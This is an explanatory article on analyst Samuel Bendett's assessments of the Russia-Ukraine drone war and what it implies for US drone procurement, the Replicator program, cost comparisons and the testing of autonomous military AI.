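# Samuel Bendett on what the drone war in Ukraine means for US defense

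## Who Bendett is and what he reports from the war

Samuel Bendett is an American analyst of the Russian military who specializes in drones, ground robots and artificial intelligence. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, drones were a supporting tool on both sides. They now do much of the scouting and most of the killing, and the Pentagon wants advice on what used to be a narrow specialty. Bendett's advice is to buy cheap drones quickly and let soldiers shape them, to be careful about how much to entrust to AI, and not to assume that a war with China or anyone else will look very different from this one. He has given this advice in articles, interviews and panel discussions, some of them with co-authors. It rests on a handful of factual claims about the war, some better supported than others.

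His main post is at CNA (the Center for Naval Analyses), a research organization in Virginia, where he advises the Russia Studies Program. He is also an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and a nonresident senior associate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), both Washington think tanks. According to CNAS's biography, *Samuel Bendett*, he has native fluency in Russian and came to CNA from the National Defense University, where he did research for the Office of the Secretary of Defense. He was interested in Russian robots years before the invasion. He told Breaking Defense (2021) that Moscow's pursuit of battle robots faced many of the same technical and policy problems as Washington's.

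Bendett once worked for Congress, but there is no sign that he has testified before it. Neither his CNAS biography nor CNA's page, *Samuel Bendett*, lists any testimony. The web address of CNAS's *The Economic Cost of Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2026) contains "congressional-testimony", but the page announces a BBC radio interview. He reaches policymakers through briefings to government, essays in the online magazine War on the Rocks, CSIS events, and podcasts such as Defense One Radio, where he has appeared repeatedly since 2022.

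### Reading Russia from the outside

Bendett works mostly from what Russians themselves publish: defense ministry statements, state media, military journals and, since 2022, the Telegram channels where volunteers raise money and soldiers thank them for quadcopters. Four months into the invasion, in *To Robot or Not to Robot?* (2022), he reviewed the pre-war material to see how well it had held up. Many announcements had few technical details, and some made wild promises. In press reports of exercises, the drones always found the enemy, often described as "saboteurs", who rarely responded. US forces train against teams whose job is to beat them. Bendett suspected that the lack of any such test in Russia explained many of the drones that Ukraine shot down early on. Still, he concluded that Western analysts had had "a good grasp of the Russian military's commitment to robotics and autonomy."

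That verdict is a little generous. Bendett could learn from official announcements and his other sources that Russia was committed to drones and what its ministry planned to buy, but not what the war would require. What happened on the battlefield surprised him. Weeks earlier, in the Defense One Radio interview *The role of drones in Russia's Ukraine invasion*, he had said that he expected Russia to use drones on a much larger scale from the first days. In December 2025 he was blunter, saying in International Policy Digest's *How Ukraine Became the World's Most Recorded War* that before 2022 nobody anticipated this kind of war and hardly anyone discussed FPV (first-person-view) drones, small craft that a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, usually into a target.

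In a May 2025 podcast interview, the Center for the National Interest's *The Drone War Over Ukraine*, Bendett warned that outsiders see only a fraction of what happens, because each side shows off its successes and tries to make the other look less capable. When Russia claimed in spring 2022 to have downed more than 600 Ukrainian drones, far more than the number of military-grade drones Ukraine was likely to be flying, Bendett neither accepted nor rejected the figure. He reasoned that if it was right, most of the losses must have been shop-bought quadcopters.

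Bendett's method is weakest on AI. He told International Policy Digest that Russian publications on the subject have become scarce since 2022. The defense ministry announced a military AI center that year, and he has heard nothing of it since. A Russian article on military AI may now spend three-quarters of its length summarizing Western programs. Bendett therefore reasons that if Ukraine is doing something, Russia probably is too. That inference is reasonable, but it rests on less direct evidence than his account of drones and volunteers, which draws on what Russians have written.

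Russian claims about AI drones are also hard to interpret because Russians and Americans use the same terms differently. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a panel held on 28 May 2025, Bendett explains that Russians use "swarm" for any group of drones, almost always with at least one human operator behind each, while the US military uses it for drones that coordinate among themselves. The host, Gregory Allen, recalls Bendett once explaining to him that Russian documents also apply "AI" to rule-based automation, whereas the Pentagon would mean machine learning.

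### What is flying

Reconnaissance drones matter most because they find the targets for everything else. Russia flies fixed-wing models such as the Orlan, Zala and Supercam, and both armies depend on the Mavic, a consumer quadcopter from the Chinese company DJI. Neither has managed to build a substitute that is as good and as cheap.

FPV drones fly most of the close-range missions. Kateryna Bondar, who presented the Ukrainian side on the CSIS panel, said they cost about $200 to $1,000 each and usually have a range of 5 to 15 kilometers. The FPV has become a general-purpose platform to which crews attach a bomb, a better camera, a radio relay or a chip for terminal guidance. Terminal guidance is software that flies the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has approved. Frames have grown from seven inches to thirteen to carry these additions. Ukraine also flies heavy multi-rotor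 bombers, adapted from crop-spraying drones, that drop their load and return.

Farther out, Russia uses loitering munitions such as the Lancet, which can reach up to 70 kilometers. It attacks cities and power plants with the Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed, a one-way attack drone that destroys itself on impact. Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. Bendett says the Geran has a range of several hundred to more than 1,500 kilometers and costs $20,000 to $70,000, depending on the version. He says Russia can launch several hundred at once, together with missiles. Allen remarked that twenty-five years ago, such range and accuracy cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a shot. Both sides now also build interceptors, drones that hunt other drones.

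Ground robots mostly carry supplies, evacuate wounded soldiers and lay mines. Few of them fight, because a small vehicle on rough ground has trouble shooting accurately. At sea, Ukraine leads with explosive boats that it steers over Starlink satellite links. These boats have severely damaged Russia's Black Sea Fleet.

### From 2,000 drones to millions

Russia went into the invasion with about 2,000 drones, according to official publications at the time. Three years later, Bendett was counting Russia's drones in the millions per year. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 2,000 were a standing fleet of military drones meant to return, while the millions are a yearly flow of mostly disposable ones. Bendett's point is that Russia was designing costly drones for long service before 2022 and now builds attritable ones, meaning drones cheap enough to lose and replace.

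In May 2025 Bendett gave two conflicting sets of figures for the number of drones used in 2024. He told the Center for the National Interest that each side had fielded around 1.4 to 1.6 million. He told the CSIS audience that Ukraine had used about 1.5 million and Russia "probably" up to 4 million.

The Ukrainian number is steady across both, and it fits reasonably well with Bondar's figure of 2 million drones produced in 2024, since some drones aren't used in the year they're made. All the uncertainty is in the Russian number, and Russia is Bendett's own field. He did not explain the gap. He may have been counting different types of drones, or "up to" may have meant a maximum well above the usual number. In April 2026, Bendett and Kofman (2026) wrote in *The Strange Rise and Fall of Russia’s Crowd Sourced Defense Industry* that Russian forces "now have relative parity" in most types of drones.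 That sounds as if Russia had been catching up, which is hard to reconcile with its being far ahead two years earlier. Bendett's figures are good evidence that both armies use millions of drones, but poor evidence of which army has more.

Drone output has kept climbing. In May 2026, Oleksandr Syrskyi, Ukraine's top commander, said Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones that year, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns* (2026). Syrskyi has reasons to make the threat sound large, but Russia's own statistics also show growth. Ukrainian News' *Russia sharply increases drone production* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, gives a 117% rise in Russian drone production between April 2025 and April 2026. Ukraine's target for 2026 is about 7 million drones of all kinds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. Bendett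 spoke to the BBC in August 2026 for a discussion that included Ukraine's plan to make millions of drones that year.

### Three weeks to three months

Bendett's claim most relevant to US policy is that technical advantages in the war are short-lived. He told the Center for the National Interest that as soon as one side gains an edge, the other counters or copies it, so the advantage lasts between three weeks and three months. He calls this mirror imaging. It happens quickly because both armies buy from the same Chinese parts market, both can examine what crashes on their side of the line, and soldiers tell manufacturers directly what has stopped working.

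His best example is the fiber-optic drone. By 2024 electronic warfare, the jamming and deceiving of radio and satellite signals, was bringing down a great many drones. A fiber-optic drone unspools a cable behind it as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so there is no radio signal to jam, and the picture is better. The spool is heavy, which leaves less room for explosives. Soldiers facing one need a physical way to stop it, such as a shotgun or a net. Russia was the first to use these drones at scale, in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops who had crossed into its Kursk region. Bendett says they wrecked Ukrainian supply lines there and were largely responsible for pushing the Ukrainians mostly out. Ukraine then fielded its own.

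Ukraine did copy fiber-optic drones. Yet nine months after Kursk, Bendett said that, by the Ukrainians' own account, Russia was still fielding them in large quantities, which suggests that copying a device is quicker than matching the other side's output. The three-month limit does not hold for sea drones or the Mavic. Ukraine's lead in sea drones lasted for years, and in May 2025 Russia's responses to them were only approaching mass production. Neither side has managed to copy the Mavic during the war. Organizational changes are also slow to copy. Ukraine launched a separate unmanned systems force in 2024, and Russia planned its equivalent for the autumn of 2025. The rule holds best for small aerial drones that anyone can assemble from commercial parts, and Bendett offered it as a rule of thumb, without data.

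Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, whom Ukrainian News cites, describes the two sides as less alike than Bendett does. He thinks Ukraine still leads in several drone technologies, while Russia has learned to copy quickly and then mass-produce. If he is right, being first matters less than Bendett's account suggests, and manufacturing capacity matters more.

### The People's VPK

Russia first got this fast through volunteers and start-ups that supplied the army directly. They were known as the "People's VPK", after the Russian abbreviation for military-industrial complex. The state arms industry was too slow for a war in which weapons change every three months. Bendett and Kofman estimate that a normal state order takes at least six years: two for research, two for design and refinement, and the rest for testing and acceptance.

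The Russian volunteer supply effort began with soldiers phoning home for boots, sleeping bags and radios. Army units could not requisition small drones that were missing from their official equipment lists, so they asked volunteers, who needed no stamps or signatures. By the fall of 2022, some of these efforts were raising 460 million rubles a month, about $6 million. Workshops followed, and between April and December 2024, according to Defense Minister Andrey Belousov, the army received more than 65 People's VPK projects, including 31 types of aerial drone and 20 electronic warfare systems. Total spending is unclear. Vladimir Putin put the money raised at 83 billion rubles, while other officials said 350 billion.

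The start-ups worked quickly, but they rarely had the means to test their products properly or build them in quantity, and the front ended up with a jumble of incompatible equipment. Bendett and Kofman quote one Russian volunteer who called much of it "clumsy, useless crap."

Bendett's view of this movement has shifted. On the CSIS panel in May 2025, he presented it as a defining feature of the war and the first semblance of a private arms industry in Russian history. Eleven months later, he and Kofman were writing about its fall. The rifle maker Kalashnikov had agreed to a joint venture with one of the best-known volunteer drone firms, and elite military drone units had taken over choosing which inventions to adopt. Donations were dwindling, and the government's blocking of Telegram from 1 April 2026 cut many volunteers off from their donors. They concluded that drone acquisition is now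 almost entirely state-funded and organized, although the army still relies on volunteers for some key items. Russia is therefore only partial evidence of what start-ups can do, because the volunteers showed what was worth building but it took the state to build it by the million.

### Why drones favor the defender

When drones carry millions of cameras and small bombs over a front line, attacking across it becomes very hard. Bendett told the CSIS audience about a "kill box" that extends 10 or 15 kilometers from the line of contact and up to 2,000 or 3,000 feet in the air, where drones can track and strike anything that moves. Drones spot an army gathering troops and vehicles for a breakthrough before the attack starts. He told the Center for the National Interest that a single well-trained drone crew can hold off an advancing platoon or even a company. He does not think drones have replaced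 artillery, whose shells are far more destructive, but they can substitute for it when shells run short.

Events in 2026 mostly support his account. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reported that small explosive drones cause around 80% of casualties and that Russian advances have largely stalled. On 19 August, Kasapoğlu (2026) judged in *Ukraine Military Situation Report* that Russia still held the initiative on land, with more than 200 engagements a day. The two reports are compatible because Russia chooses where to attack but gains little ground by attacking.

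Kursk is a difficult case because drones there helped Russia retake territory. They deprived the Ukrainian defenders of supplies, which made a massed assault unnecessary. Drones protect defenders from attacking troops much better than they protect the supply routes behind them. Russia has since extended this approach. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes a Russian effort, growing since late 2025, to hit logistics and other targets as far as 100 to 120 kilometers behind the front. The effort intensified in January 2026, after Russian developers began fitting Starlink terminals to drones in large numbers.

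Bendett's emphasis seems to have moved the same way. In August 2026 he joined Eugene Rumer of the Carnegie Endowment on Defense & Aerospace Report's *Bendett & Rumer on Tenuous Nature of Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2026) to discuss the struggle for advantage at the front, autonomy, ground robots and what North Korea is learning from the war. A day later he gave an interview to the Drone Wars Podcast, CNAS's *Russia Technology Expert Says Ukraine's Drone War Erased the Front Line* (2026). Fifteen months earlier he had been talking about a strip 10 or 15 kilometers deep.

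## Cheap drones, fast procurement and Replicator

Most of Bendett's advice on American procurement comes from one answer he gave in late 2025, when International Policy Digest asked him how Western militaries should adjust to the pace of innovation in Ukraine. He said they should cut through bureaucracy, get equipment to soldiers sooner, and give them a real say in what it does and how it changes. He also wanted many more small companies to compete for the work. He said large contractors often build what a government agreed to years earlier, then take it through long testing and certification. He called this normal and noted that Russians complain about it too.

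Combined with what he told the CSIS audience that May, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Cheap drones in large numbers now do work that once needed a few costly systems.
2. A drone design goes out of date within weeks or months.
3. Soldiers are the first to notice when a design stops working, and small firms can change a product faster than large ones.
4. The Pentagon should therefore buy faster, admit smaller firms and let soldiers shape requirements.

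The war strongly supports the claims about mass and short-lived designs, at least for small drones. The case for small firms is weaker, since Russia's volunteers invented quickly but needed the state to build in quantity. Ukraine offers better evidence for small firms. According to CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, based on more than 50 interviews, the Ukrainian government largely left its old arms industry alone and set up a second purchasing system beside it, with its own budget and simpler rules. Almost 700 frontline units can now buy equipment approved by the defense ministry directly from commercial vendors. Units describe a problem instead of writing a specification, and companies pay for their own early development. Nearly a third of Ukraine's weapons spending goes through this commercial channel.

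Ukraine's established defense industry continued to make tanks, missiles and artillery, which start-ups could not have produced in time. Bendett spoke about how militaries select "weapons and systems" in general, but Ukraine's example supports his advice mainly for drones, electronic warfare and software.

The US Army has also failed to listen to its soldiers. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Steckler (2026) describes how the Army tried to pair Apache attack helicopters with the Shadow, an aging reconnaissance drone. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apache could handle. Units began deploying without their Shadows, but the Army kept the program until 2025. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, served in a squadron that won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing. He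 blames a culture that promoted people who reported success and gave junior leaders few ways to report failure.

### What the money buys

At CSIS, Gregory Allen said that the most expensive version of the Global Hawk, a high-altitude American surveillance drone, can cost $220 million. That would buy about 3,100 to 11,000 Shahed-type drones at Bendett's price of $20,000 to $70,000 each. NPR's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026) puts the Global Hawk's price at roughly $130 million, enough for about 1,900 to 6,500.

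These ratios are startling, but they compare aircraft that do different jobs. A Global Hawk can watch a coastline for a day, while a Shahed is built to crash into a target such as a power station. Bendett called the big American drones "undisputable champions" in their class, but he worries that there are few of them, that they fly slowly, and that the United States developed its lead against enemies who could not shoot them down. He thinks the interceptors now appearing over Ukraine could threaten them too. Allen added that Iran has already shot down a Global Hawk and that the Houthis in Yemen have destroyed a good many of the smaller Predators and Reapers. The ratios therefore mostly measure how much a force loses when it loses one aircraft.

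A Tomahawk cruise missile makes a fairer comparison, because it is also a long-range, one-way weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the latest versions at roughly $2.5 million each, the price of about 36 to 125 Shaheds. This still overstates the drone's advantage, because defenders stop a larger share of drones than of missiles. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* estimates that Russia spends roughly $350,000 on Shahed-type drones for every target it hits, against around $1 million with its most cost-effective missile. That advantage of about three to one is large, though far smaller than the gap in unit prices, and it leaves out whatever Ukraine spends on shooting down the other drones.

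### What the calendar does to a design

If an advantage lasts between three weeks and three months, as Bendett says, a 24-month program spans roughly 8 to 35 such cycles. No committee can write a specification at the start that will still suit the eighth cycle. It can specify the parts that age slowly, such as the frame and the connectors, and make the radio, camera and software easy to replace. A mediocre drone that a crew can refit in an afternoon may therefore be a better purchase than an excellent one that has to go back to the factory.

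Bendett doesn't address a tension in his advice that follows from the same arithmetic. Fielding drones in large numbers requires stockpiles, which become outdated. Ukraine uses its drones almost as fast as it makes them, whereas an army at peace that buys a million will store most of them. It would do better to buy enough for training, keep replacing them, and pay for factories that can expand production quickly, although it is harder to persuade a legislature to fund this than to buy a million drones.

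### The drone dominance memo

Bendett said that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memo on drones, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (10 July 2025), "captures that idea" of faster purchasing with soldiers in charge. Much of the memo reads like Bendett's advice written as orders.

Hegseth's directive lets colonels and their equivalents buy, test and train with small drones, including ones their own troops have built. It reclassifies drones of up to 55 pounds as consumable goods, so units can account for them more like ammunition than aircraft. Weapons boards have 30 days to answer a request to arm a small drone. The Pentagon is to buy in small lots, refreshed every few months, before it places large orders. Troops should be able to swap parts and payloads, and to update software within hours of an automated security check. Hegseth also told the department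 to rate contracting officers on speed and flexibility. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth directive on ‘unleashing U.S. military drone dominance’ includes deadlines* (2025) lists the main dates, including cheap, expendable drones for every squad by the end of 2026 and drones in all major training events by 2027.

Small lots and swappable parts are a sensible response to designs that become obsolete in weeks. The memo does much less to address the supply of parts. Ukraine and Russia built their drone fleets from Chinese components, but American law restricts the US military's use of Chinese drones and components, and Hegseth could permit only narrow exceptions, for purposes such as research and training.

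Large orders followed anyway, as the U.S. Army reported in *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. Klare (2025), in *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*, describes a plan to buy vast numbers of disposable drones while still buying a smaller number of costlier, more capable ones. That plan is compatible with what Bendett said about the Global Hawk.

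### Replicator

The Pentagon had already tried to buy cheap drones quickly. On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, a program to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose in combat, within 18 to 24 months. China was the main reason for the program. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, the acquisition specialist Bill Greenwalt said the idea might seem compelling, "although perhaps lagging or reactive", given what cheap drones had already done in Ukraine and elsewhere.

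Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, give an insiders' history of Replicator in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026). Replicator had no office or budget line of its own. The armed services nominated drones that were already in development, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, coordinated the work. Normally one office confirms that a weapon meets a military need and passes a memo to the next. Hicks's team instead settled the question with the offices on a secure call. Selection can take one to two years, but the team made its first selections by December 2023, and the first systems reached troops in May 2024. More than 30 companies won contracts, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defense industry.

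The choice of drones was less impressive. Air Force Times' *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* reported a plan for 2,500 to 3,000 systems, over half of them the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the American company AeroVironment. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* puts the Switchblade's price at well over $100,000 and compares it with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300. That comparison is harsh because the Switchblade flies farther than a $300 drone, but it also costs more than the most expensive Geran, which flies much farther. Hicks budgeted about $1 billion over two years for Replicator, or $330,000 to $400,000 per planned system. Some of that money went on software and robot boats, but the cost per system is still far above what Bendett means by attritable.

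Public evidence suggests that Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by its August 2025 deadline. T.S. Allen, who directed the program's first phase until that summer, said at Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that when he left, hundreds of drones had reached the troops and thousands more were on contract. He counted this as "mission accomplished" because many units that had no modern drones now had some, though he thought land forces probably needed about ten times as many. Steckler and the Congressional Research Service, which Responsible Statecraft cites, also put the number in the hundreds. Hicks and Sherman say that the program was on track when they left in January 2025 and that they don't know whether it met its target.

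Replicator almost certainly didn't keep its promise to field thousands of drones. Drones still on order don't count as fielded. Its defenders have a better case when they argue that it was meant to teach the Pentagon how to buy differently, but the people making this argument, including Hicks, Sherman and T.S. Allen, are assessing their own work.

They and the critics also disagree about why Replicator fell short. Hicks deliberately worked through the services and their existing budgets because senators who controlled the money disliked separate funds, and because she believed that centrally run reforms end when the people running them leave. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that this arrangement slowed it down. The services insisted on using their existing contracts, a committee of officers who may have lacked the technical knowledge picked the aircraft, and two offices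 managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and the other for the munition. Responsible Statecraft, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that some systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon chose them, and that the Pentagon struggled to find software to command many different drones at once.

Replicator sped up decisions at the top but left much of the ordinary buying process in place. Soldiers also gave their feedback late. T.S. Allen recalled that a brigade commander visited his office in May 2025 and said the new drones were among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what needed fixing. In Ukraine, a manufacturer would hear such complaints before the army placed a big order.

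Bendett has said little about Replicator. He and David Kirichenko, a journalist who covers the war, wrote an article for West Point's Modern War Institute in January 2025. Its opening, which appears in CNAS's *Battlefield Drones and the Accelerating Autonomous Arms Race in Ukraine* (2025), mentions Replicator once, as a way for the US military to deploy cheap autonomous systems faster. They add that the military is working with companies to test equipment in Ukraine for possible use in future wars, and that the Pentagon has a chance to learn how to combine advanced software with drones it can mass-produce. They don't judge there whether Replicator was working, so it would be wrong to call Bendett a champion or a critic of the program.

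Replicator continued past its deadline under other names. In 2025 the first phase moved to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command, and a second phase, for defending bases against drones, moved to an interagency task force. The spending is hard to audit. The Pentagon did not respond when The Washington Times (2025) asked that November for the total value of Replicator contracts. The administration has since requested around $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, about 55 times Replicator's two-year budget.

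### Can a country at peace move this fast?

Bendett concedes one objection to his advice, that the United States, unlike Ukraine, is not fighting for its survival. He told International Policy Digest that the country would innovate much faster if it were. His example is the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter that went from blueprint to flying prototype in about five months. He said the United States is not in that psychological or financial state today, so habits from before 2022 persist.

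The Mustang is a more interesting example than he makes it. Britain ordered it in 1940, when the United States was still at peace, so an American company was meeting another country's urgent need. The first version was quick to build but flawed, and the plane became an outstanding high-altitude fighter only after engineers replaced its American engine with the British Merlin. Something similar is possible now, since American firms can test and sell drones in Ukraine. Steckler reports that companies backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, have done so, and that their drones have flown thousands of missions.

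The Pentagon has also moved quickly in wars that did not threaten the country's survival. Hicks and Sherman point to the mine-resistant trucks that Defense Secretary Robert Gates rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan, which cut casualties by about 75% compared with Humvees. A more recent case is LUCAS, an American one-way attack drone copied from the Shahed. According to Steckler, its maker, SpektreWorks, may have as few as fifteen employees. The company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and LUCAS was flying in combat against Iran less than a year later. LUCAS is about the best American evidence for Bendett's view of small firms, although Steckler cautions that nobody knows how many drones SpektreWorks can build. The trucks had a defense secretary's personal attention and an almost unlimited budget, and both projects used proven designs. The United States can evidently move this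 fast in exceptional cases, but Bendett wants it to do so routinely.

Kathleen McInnis and Ollie Shepers argue in Breaking Defense's *Everyone is learning the wrong lessons from Ukraine's drone war*, published in August 2026, that foreigners pay too much attention to Ukraine's drones. They say foreigners should copy the way operators, engineers and officials keep changing the drones, so that improved versions return to the front within weeks. The two run a company that sells Ukrainian technology and know-how to Americans, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is still good. Bendett would probably accept most of it, since his own advice centers on soldiers' input and rapid revision. It is a stronger objection to officials who measure progress by the number of drones ordered than it is to him.

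### The American record in 2026

In April and May 2026, about 3,500 American soldiers, most of them from an armored brigade, trained at Hohenfels in Germany against a force that included Ukrainian drone operators. The Americans reportedly fared poorly. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped shape Replicator, discusses the exercise in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal. He was not surprised by the result, because the Ukrainians had more than four years of practice and the Americans had never faced an enemy who flew drones and dropped explosives so persistently.

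The exercise suggests a limit to what procurement can fix, though one exercise is weak evidence about a whole army, and holding it at all was a sign that the Army wanted to learn. If the Ukrainians won mainly through experience, buying the same drones faster would not have saved the Americans. Steckler's training figures also suggest this limit. Ukrainian soldiers say an FPV pilot needs about three months to become even minimally effective, while the Army's new small-drone course lasts three weeks.

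Later news was also discouraging. The Army decided to return an airborne battalion in Europe to its old mission less than a year after assigning it to work out how to use drones. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll, who had pushed for more drones, resigned in August. General Randy George, the Army chief whom Bendett and Kirichenko had quoted on the value of small, attritable drones, had also left. Horowitz warns against reading too much into these changes, since the acting chief was undoing many of his predecessor's decisions and Hegseth's drone program continued. Still, they show how much the American effort depends on particular people staying in their jobs.

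The war with Iran was a more serious test. In its opening days, NPR reported, an Iranian drone killed six American service members at an operations center in Kuwait. Ukraine had by then been defending itself against Shaheds for more than three years, but Dara Massicot, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in March 2026, found no sign that US forces in the region or the Gulf states had copied Ukraine's low-cost defenses.

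Steckler identifies eight bottlenecks in such learning: technology, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Bendett's advice applies most directly to bureaucracy. Giving soldiers a voice may also help with culture, and admitting small firms may help with industry. But following his advice would not train pilots, rewrite doctrine or persuade Congress to retire old aircraft.

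It also wouldn't make American drones cheap. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because weapons makers can't use Chinese components. That may be an exaggeration, but a worker at one Ukrainian drone company earns about $500 a month, while a comparable American earns over $5,000. A fiber-optic drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall and its British partner won the first round of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition, which had over $1 billion in contracts at stake. It scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

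Steckler thinks a major war with China would remove most of the barriers, but perhaps too late, because factories, alternative suppliers and new doctrine all take time to build. He therefore wants the Pentagon to start now, accept more failures and invest in small specialized firms, including foreign ones. He and Bendett largely agree on those points. But Steckler would not remove every obstacle, and he especially wants the Pentagon to modernize testing rather than gut it.

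## Autonomy and the case for testing military AI

A remotely piloted drone depends on its radio link and its pilot, and in Ukraine each army jams the other's links and hunts its pilots. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes how Rubicon, Russia's elite drone center, targets the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian crews rely on. A fiber-optic cable prevents jamming, but the drone still needs a pilot at the other end. Bendett told International Policy Digest in late 2025 that the most workable answer for now is to make drones less dependent on their operators.

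There are several ways to do that, and they carry very different risks.

| Arrangement | Who picks the target | What jamming does |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The pilot, who flies the drone all the way | Can bring the drone down at any point |
| Terminal guidance | The pilot, who then hands over the last stretch | Nothing, once the software has locked on |
| Human-directed group (often a "swarm" in Russian usage) | One or more pilots | Depends on what each drone can do without its pilot |
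| Fully autonomous weapon | Software, with no further human decision | Nothing, if the drone has no link to jam |

The Molniya, a Russian fixed-wing drone built from foam and plywood, shows how simple terminal guidance can be. The operator marks a target, and software on the drone tracks whatever stands out there by its contrast and movement, correcting the flight path even if the link fails. The software cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor, so hitting the right target depends on the operator having picked correctly. Bondar reports that every mass-produced version has this feature and that the basic model cost about $300 at first. Russia reportedly launched some 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, against about 400 of the much more expensive Lancets.

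A drone that navigates without satellite signals isn't a fully autonomous weapon as long as a person has chosen what it will hit. But the targeting software may matter more than the aircraft. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. If a program picks the targets and a tired officer approves them one after another, having a human fly the drone matters less.

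### Has Russia already crossed the line?

In May 2025 Bendett told the CSIS audience that Russia's AI drones were not autonomous and still needed an operator to approve the target. Late that year he said most drones on both sides remained under human control and nobody had yet seen fully autonomous swarms or widespread AI systems operating independently.

Bondar, who had sat beside him on the CSIS panel, concluded in April 2026 that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. The drone, the V2U, carries up to three kilograms of explosive about 40 to 60 kilometers. Those Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other means of outside communication. They had an Nvidia computer powerful enough to run image recognition and, reportedly, a neural network trained to spot vehicles,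 infrastructure and people.

The missing modem is good evidence that nobody was steering those drones in flight, but a drone with no radio could also fly to coordinates that someone loaded before launch. Bondar relies on the computer, the recovered software and what Ukrainians observed to show that software chose the targets.

In Bondar's most alarming case, from May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. But V2Us still had modems in June and July, so an operator may have been involved, which makes the case weaker evidence of autonomy. Bondar also suggests that the drones recognize one another by markings painted on their wings, which would let them coordinate without radio, but she says she can't confirm this.

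Bendett knew about the V2U when he gave his late-2025 interview, and pointed out that nearly everything known about it comes from Ukrainian sources. His judgment still holds for most drones, because the V2U is unusual. But it is probably an exception to his unqualified statement in May 2025 that Russia's AI drones were not autonomous. An unconfirmed report also describes a Ukrainian strike in which ten drones attacked with no human decision, which would mean that both armies have used autonomous drones in combat.

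### What Bendett and Pinelis argued

Bendett's fullest statement on what the United States should do about all this predates the V2U. Writing in War on the Rocks in January 2024, Bendett and Pinelis (2024), in *How the West Can Match Russia in Drone Innovation*, urged the Pentagon to put money and leadership into AI assurance, the testing and evidence that show a system works as intended and fails safely. Jane Pinelis, an engineer at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, had earlier led AI assurance at the Pentagon. Their case goes like this:

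1. Russia tries unproven AI in combat and learns from the results.
2. The United States tests first, under Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.
3. It lacks the infrastructure, methods, money and staff to test AI properly.
4. If a war comes before that changes, it will have to field AI whose risks it doesn't know, or fight mostly with traditional weapons.
5. The only way to avoid that choice is to pay for assurance now.

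Despite the article's title, Bendett and Pinelis argue against copying Russia. They want American testing to become good enough that being cautious no longer takes so much time.

### Does trial by combat work?

Their evidence that Russia was getting results was thin, as they partly admitted. In August 2023 a volunteer group called the Tsar's Wolves announced the Shturm 1.2, a heavy quadcopter that could supposedly make decisions and drop its munitions independently of the operator. But by the makers' description, the operator puts a crosshair on the target and the drone works out when to release the munitions, which makes it an automated bombsight.

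Another volunteer group unveiled the Ovod, an FPV drone that was claimed to hit still and moving targets with up to 90% accuracy and to have been tested in Ukraine. The percentage means little without the number of flights or the conditions. Bendett and Pinelis treated both drones as unproven. They noted that onboard AI can draw a lot of power, which is a problem for a drone as small as the Ovod. They still found the claims plausible, partly because companies were selling drone AI software for less than $50, and partly because a Swiss-based team had just built a drone that beat human racers, though it did badly when conditions changed abruptly.

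The article opens with the complaint that too few people recognize how effective Russia's reckless approach has been, but its examples are two drones that may not have worked. The flyingpenguin blog post *How to Speed Up Military Drone Innovation in America* called the analysis superficial and accused it of treating lower reliability standards as innovation. The criticism is unfair to two people who were asking for more testing, but they did take Russia's success too much for granted.

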